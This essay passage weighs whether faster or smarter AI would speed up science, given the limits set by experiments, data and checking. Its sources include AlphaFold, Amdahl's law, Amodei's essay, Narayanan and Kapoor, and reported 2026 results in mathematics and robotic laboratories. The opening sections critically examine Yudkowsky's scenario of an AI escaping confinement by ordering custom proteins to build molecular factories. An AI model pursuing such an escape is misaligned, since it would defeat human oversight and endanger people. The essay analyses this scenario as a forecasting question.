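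He jokes in a footnote that an AI might take over the world in four days and complain that it had to wait twenty thousand subjective years for its proteins to arrive. Such an AI would have to think about two million times as fast as a person. The delivery would still take days, which is a short wait for everyone else, but an AI that thinks at human speed would gain no extra thinking time during it.

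### After protein folding

Yudkowsky also named a specific way an AI could get out of the box. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. For decades, biologists could read a protein's sequence far more easily than they could find its shape. If predicting the shape "can be solved as a purely cognitive problem", he wrote, molecular nanotechnology "is liable to follow very soon thereafter". In this scenario, an AI orders custom proteins by email and uses them to build molecular factories that can make faster computers. He made this claim within a series of objections and replies, but he used it again when he summarised his own view.

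In 2020 DeepMind entered its program AlphaFold 2 in a contest to predict the shapes of proteins from their sequences, using proteins whose shapes experimenters had measured but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and biologists regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental measurement. AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting the shapes of single proteins.

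AlphaFold 2 relied on past experiments. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures from a public database that biologists had been filling since 1971, mostly by growing crystals of a protein and firing X-rays at them. Yudkowsky had counted "vast amounts of pregathered data" among the advantages of a modern superintelligence, so an AI in his scenario could have used the same database. This weakens the possible defense that his condition was never met because AlphaFold 2 needed experimental data.

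By 2022 DeepMind had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Experimenters use the predictions to interpret their X-ray data, and designers make new proteins that attach to a chosen target. But these advances have not led to molecular nanotechnology, and nobody has used designed proteins to build a general-purpose molecular factory. A predicted structure doesn't show how the protein moves or what it will do among thousands of others in a cell, so designers still have to make their proteins and test them.

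The years since 2020 don't refute Yudkowsky's scenario, because he imagined an AI clever enough to solve protein folding and everything after it, while AlphaFold 2 is a narrow program that can't plan a factory or order anything. This is the best defense of the scenario, but it also removes the reason he gave for expecting the scenario to be quick. If protein folding was not the main obstacle, the obstacles are in the later steps, and he gave no argument that thought alone would overcome them.

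In 2013, some of the best work on protein shapes came from Foldit, an online game in which members of the public fold proteins by hand. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that better algorithms would bring large gains, and he was right on this narrower point.

### When forty per cent is waiting

Amdahl's law, which also limits how much AI can speed up work at Anthropic, gives a rough idea of what waiting costs. If a share *w* of a project's time goes into waiting for experiments, and the thinking becomes *s* times as fast, the project's pace rises by a factor of

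1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*).

If *w* is 40 per cent, unlimited thinking speed would make the project 1/0.4, or 2.5, times as fast. The table compares this with projects that involve more or less waiting.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 1.1 times as fast | Thinking 10 times as fast | Unlimited thinking speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.09 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 40 per cent | 1.06 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
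| 90 per cent | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, the engineer Karthik Duraisamy (2025) applies this reasoning to several sciences. He guesses that thought and routine mathematical labour make up perhaps 90 per cent of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, so AI could plausibly bring a decade of progress in a year. He calls the analysis simplistic, because the shares may change once AI passes some threshold of ability.

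The shares can change because better researchers may need fewer experiments. Suppose the 40 per cent of time spent waiting consists of ten experiments, one after another, and a researcher with better judgement finds the answer after eight. Waiting falls to 32 per cent of the original project time. If thinking speed stays the same, the project takes 92 per cent as long, so it goes 1.09 times as fast. With unlimited thinking speed, it would go 3.1 times as fast, above the supposed limit of 2.5.

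Amdahl's law therefore sets a firm limit on the gains from faster thinking but not from better thinking, which could make some experiments unnecessary. How much time a slightly smarter AI would save depends on how many of today's experiments are avoidable. Better judgement could save a lot of time in a field where experiments fail mostly because people chose them badly, but very little where nobody could have known the results beforehand.

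### Amodei's five limits

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, asks how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon. He compares intelligence to air force pilots, who are no use without planes, and suggests what else intelligence might need to be useful.

Experiments can be slow because processes in the outside world, such as the growth of cells and animals, go no faster when the experimenter is clever. Researchers may also lack data. Particle physicists, for example, have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Research is also limited by laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials,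 and by the laws of physics, which nothing can get around.

Amodei thinks most of these limits loosen with time. An AI can't make a mouse age faster, but it might find a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish. He therefore expects biology to go about ten times as fast, with 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He doesn't expect it to go a hundred times as fast, because some experiments have to be done one after another. A treatment that needs five six-month rounds of testing takes two and a half years to test, however many others are being tested at the same time.

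He assumes millions of copies of an AI, each smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. That is far more than a slightly smarter AI, yet he forecasts only a tenfold speedup. This makes his essay an awkward source for anyone who expects an AI with a small lead in ability to outpace human research.

He does argue that ability matters greatly for making major discoveries. By his estimate, more than half of progress in biology comes from about one such discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. The same few people often make several of them, often on small budgets. He also thinks many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. His example is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that biologists adapted from a defence system in bacteria. He says they had known of the bacterial system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to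 see that they could use it to edit genes.

CRISPR is a less clear case than he suggests. In 1987 researchers had seen only an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. They didn't notice until 2005 that parts of it matched DNA from viruses, and it took an experiment on yogurt bacteria, published in 2007, to show that the pattern helps protect bacteria against viruses. Another experiment, in 2011, identified a missing component. A cleverer biologist could have asked the right questions sooner, but much of the 25 years after 1987 went into finding facts that nobody could have worked out from the data available then. The same people may also succeed repeatedly because of cumulative advantage rather than ability.

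His point about clinical trials is stronger. He says they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. This is statistically sound, because the number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect. A drug with twice the effect needs only a quarter of the patients, so designing better drugs also makes trials cheaper. Regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccines against COVID in about nine months, partly because the vaccines worked so well. Treatments for ageing are harder to test, because one meant to add decades of life may take decades to show a benefit unless researchers find an early sign that it works.

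A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doesn't see how anyone could be confident that there are no ways to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks. Amodei doesn't claim this, and his estimate of a tenfold speedup depends on finding ways around them. But he does think further gains in intelligence would eventually add little, and the critic's doubt is fair there because nobody has shown at what level of intelligence that would happen.

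### More papers, less progress

Amodei's limits mostly concern how researchers study nature, while the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor worry more about how researchers interact with each other. In their 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, they point out that the number of papers published per year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by every measure they could find, stayed constant or slowed.

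Each of these measures has faults. In one survey, scientists comparing Nobel-winning discoveries rated those of earlier decades about as highly as later ones. Another study found that about 90 per cent of the discoveries honoured in 1970 were less than twenty years old, but only half of those honoured in 2015 were. That may mean that great discoveries have become rarer, or that committees take longer to recognise them. A third measure counts a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, and by this definition AlphaFold isn't disruptive.

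Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that science has slowed because researchers publish too many papers. Scientists can read only so many, so when thousands more appear, they rely on those already widely cited and overlook unfamiliar ideas. Universities also reward people for the number of papers they publish, which discourages spending years on one risky question. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the slowdown is mainly due to the easy discoveries being gone, since new tools keep opening new fields. If they are right, AI that helps people write papers faster would add to the number of papers without speeding up science.

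They add that faster work can mean more mistakes. Errors in the use of machine learning had already affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields before chatbots became common. A review of over 400 papers that used AI to diagnose COVID found none that was clinically useful. Accurate predictions can also keep a bad theory in use. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the movements of the planets very well by adding more and more small circles to the orbits. A program that only improved such predictions would have given them less reason to look for a better theory.

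*AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an article in *Science*, gives some evidence of a bottleneck in research. It describes how publishing becomes slower and more expensive because people need to check AI-generated papers.

This is a good argument against treating a large number of papers as research output, but it applies much less to an AI that is better than people at choosing problems. Narayanan and Kapoor describe scientists who use AI to do more of what universities already reward. An AI whose owner wanted correct and useful results would have no reason to write papers for their own sake, and it could read far more of the literature than any person. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AI could help find errors and that a slowdown isn't certain.

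Amodei's own evidence fits their account well. He says some major discoveries came late because other scientists wouldn't support promising work, and he cites mRNA vaccines, whose inventor, Katalin Karikó, struggled for years to get grants for the research. She didn't lack ability, so a slightly smarter researcher might have been refused the same grants, though an AI with a rich owner wouldn't have needed them.

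In his slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sorts the limits on human ability by task. Chess is limited by computation, so a machine can go far beyond people, but medical research is limited by knowledge that somebody has to get by treating patients and seeing what happens. He thinks most tasks aren't like chess. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates the thesis he shares with Kapoor and adds that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" outside the AI. Safety rules for drug trials are one example. The fourth premise therefore depends partly on what people choose to allow, which more intelligence can't settle.

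### Mathematics in 2026

If instruments are what hold AI back, it should do best where nobody needs them. The results of 2026 fit this prediction. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems with definite answers, and Tier 4 is its research-level part. The best AI score was about 5 per cent when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

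The two scores aren't exactly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections can't account for most of such a large rise. But the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, so solving them adds nothing to mathematics.

Some recent results produced with AI needed no new experiments. cpwalker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* recounts a January 2026 *New Scientist* report that amateurs working with AI had stunned mathematicians with their progress on old problems. In February, physicists reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had spotted a pattern in formulas for how gluons scatter. (Gluons are the particles that hold atomic nuclei together.) Physicists had studied these formulas for forty years. The discovery needed no accelerator because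 the pattern follows from a theory physicists already accept. It doesn't help them choose between theories that go further, which Amodei says they lack the data to do.

The largest claim came in October, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports that they include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spread out. It says they also include a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain errors.

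A Lean proof leaves little doubt that the conclusion follows, but someone still has to check that the Lean statement matches the manuscript's claim, and no program can determine whether the result is worth having. The figure of 722 is also only a count of papers, and doesn't measure how the model would compare with people given the same working hours. Even so, if most of the results hold up, AI is now producing a large amount of new mathematics.

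### Laboratory science in 2026

There is no comparable collection of results from laboratories. On 23 September, Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new system of enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. *The New York Times* then asked, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, how much of this was Claude's work. A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If that is right, the discovery depended on four years of other people's laboratory experiments, and the dispute is about how much Claude added to them.

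Automated laboratories give AI more direct control over experiments. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory and asked it to lower the cost of making a protein using the contents of broken-up cells instead of living ones. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, robots made them and measured the yield, and GPT-5 used the results to propose more. After more than 36,000 mixtures, it had cut the cost by 40 per cent.

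The robots tested those mixtures in six rounds of about 6,000 each. This is the pattern Amodei describes, in which a huge number of experiments run in parallel and a few have to run in sequence. The task also suited robots because the protein glows, so they could measure success quickly. But OpenAI and Ginkgo tested only one protein, and people still had to handle some of the materials and improve the procedures.

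The developers of the A-Lab, an earlier robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, first reported in 2023 that in 17 days it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded in 2024 that it had made no new materials. They thought its software had misread the X-ray patterns that show what a sample contains. The robots could mix and heat powders around the clock, but this was of little use without a reliable way to identify what they had made.

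People's manual skill can also limit experiments. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They worked on a series of standard biology tasks over several weeks, 77 of them with AI chatbots and the internet and 76 with only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the core series, compared with five in the internet-only group.

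The people with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. For instance, 69 per cent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference that chance would produce about one time in seventeen. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data are compatible with anything from a moderate disadvantage to more than twice the success rate. The trial suggests that good advice is a poor substitute for hands-on practice. However, the chatbots dated from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 may give better help. The participants were also beginners following known procedures, so the trial did not directly test discovery.

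### Instruments or easy checking

AI has advanced much further in mathematics than in laboratory science, as we would expect if sensors and actuators were the limit. But results in mathematics are also easier to check than results in biology, since a computer can check a formal proof in seconds. *Does AI speed up research?* predicts that AI will struggle with hard discoveries except in fields, such as mathematics, where checking is easy.

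Proofs are easy to check, so an AI can discard its bad ideas, and one good proof in a thousand attempts is enough. Easy checking also helps a company train the AI, because a program can mark millions of answers and the company can reward the correct ones. AI may therefore be better at mathematics than at biology. If so, the contrast between the fields doesn't show what would happen to an AI equally good at both.

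In a laboratory, though, checking is hard to separate from instruments, because researchers check ideas by experiment. A biologist tests an idea about a cell by doing something to the cell and observing the result. GPT-5 did well with Ginkgo's robots because they produced thousands of quick, reliable results, while the A-Lab's claims did not hold up because its results were unreliable. Better sensors and actuators would make biology easier to check, and so more like mathematics, both for an AI doing research and for a company training one.

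Subjects that need no instruments but whose answers are hard to check would be a better test. Historians, for example, argue about causes using documents that an AI can read as easily as they can, and no program can grade their conclusions. If AI soon outdid the best historians as clearly as it has improved at mathematics, the shortage of instruments would look like the main limit on it in biology. If it didn't, the difficulty of checking answers would be at least part of the problem, and robotic laboratories would help only as far as their measurements could show which ideas were right.
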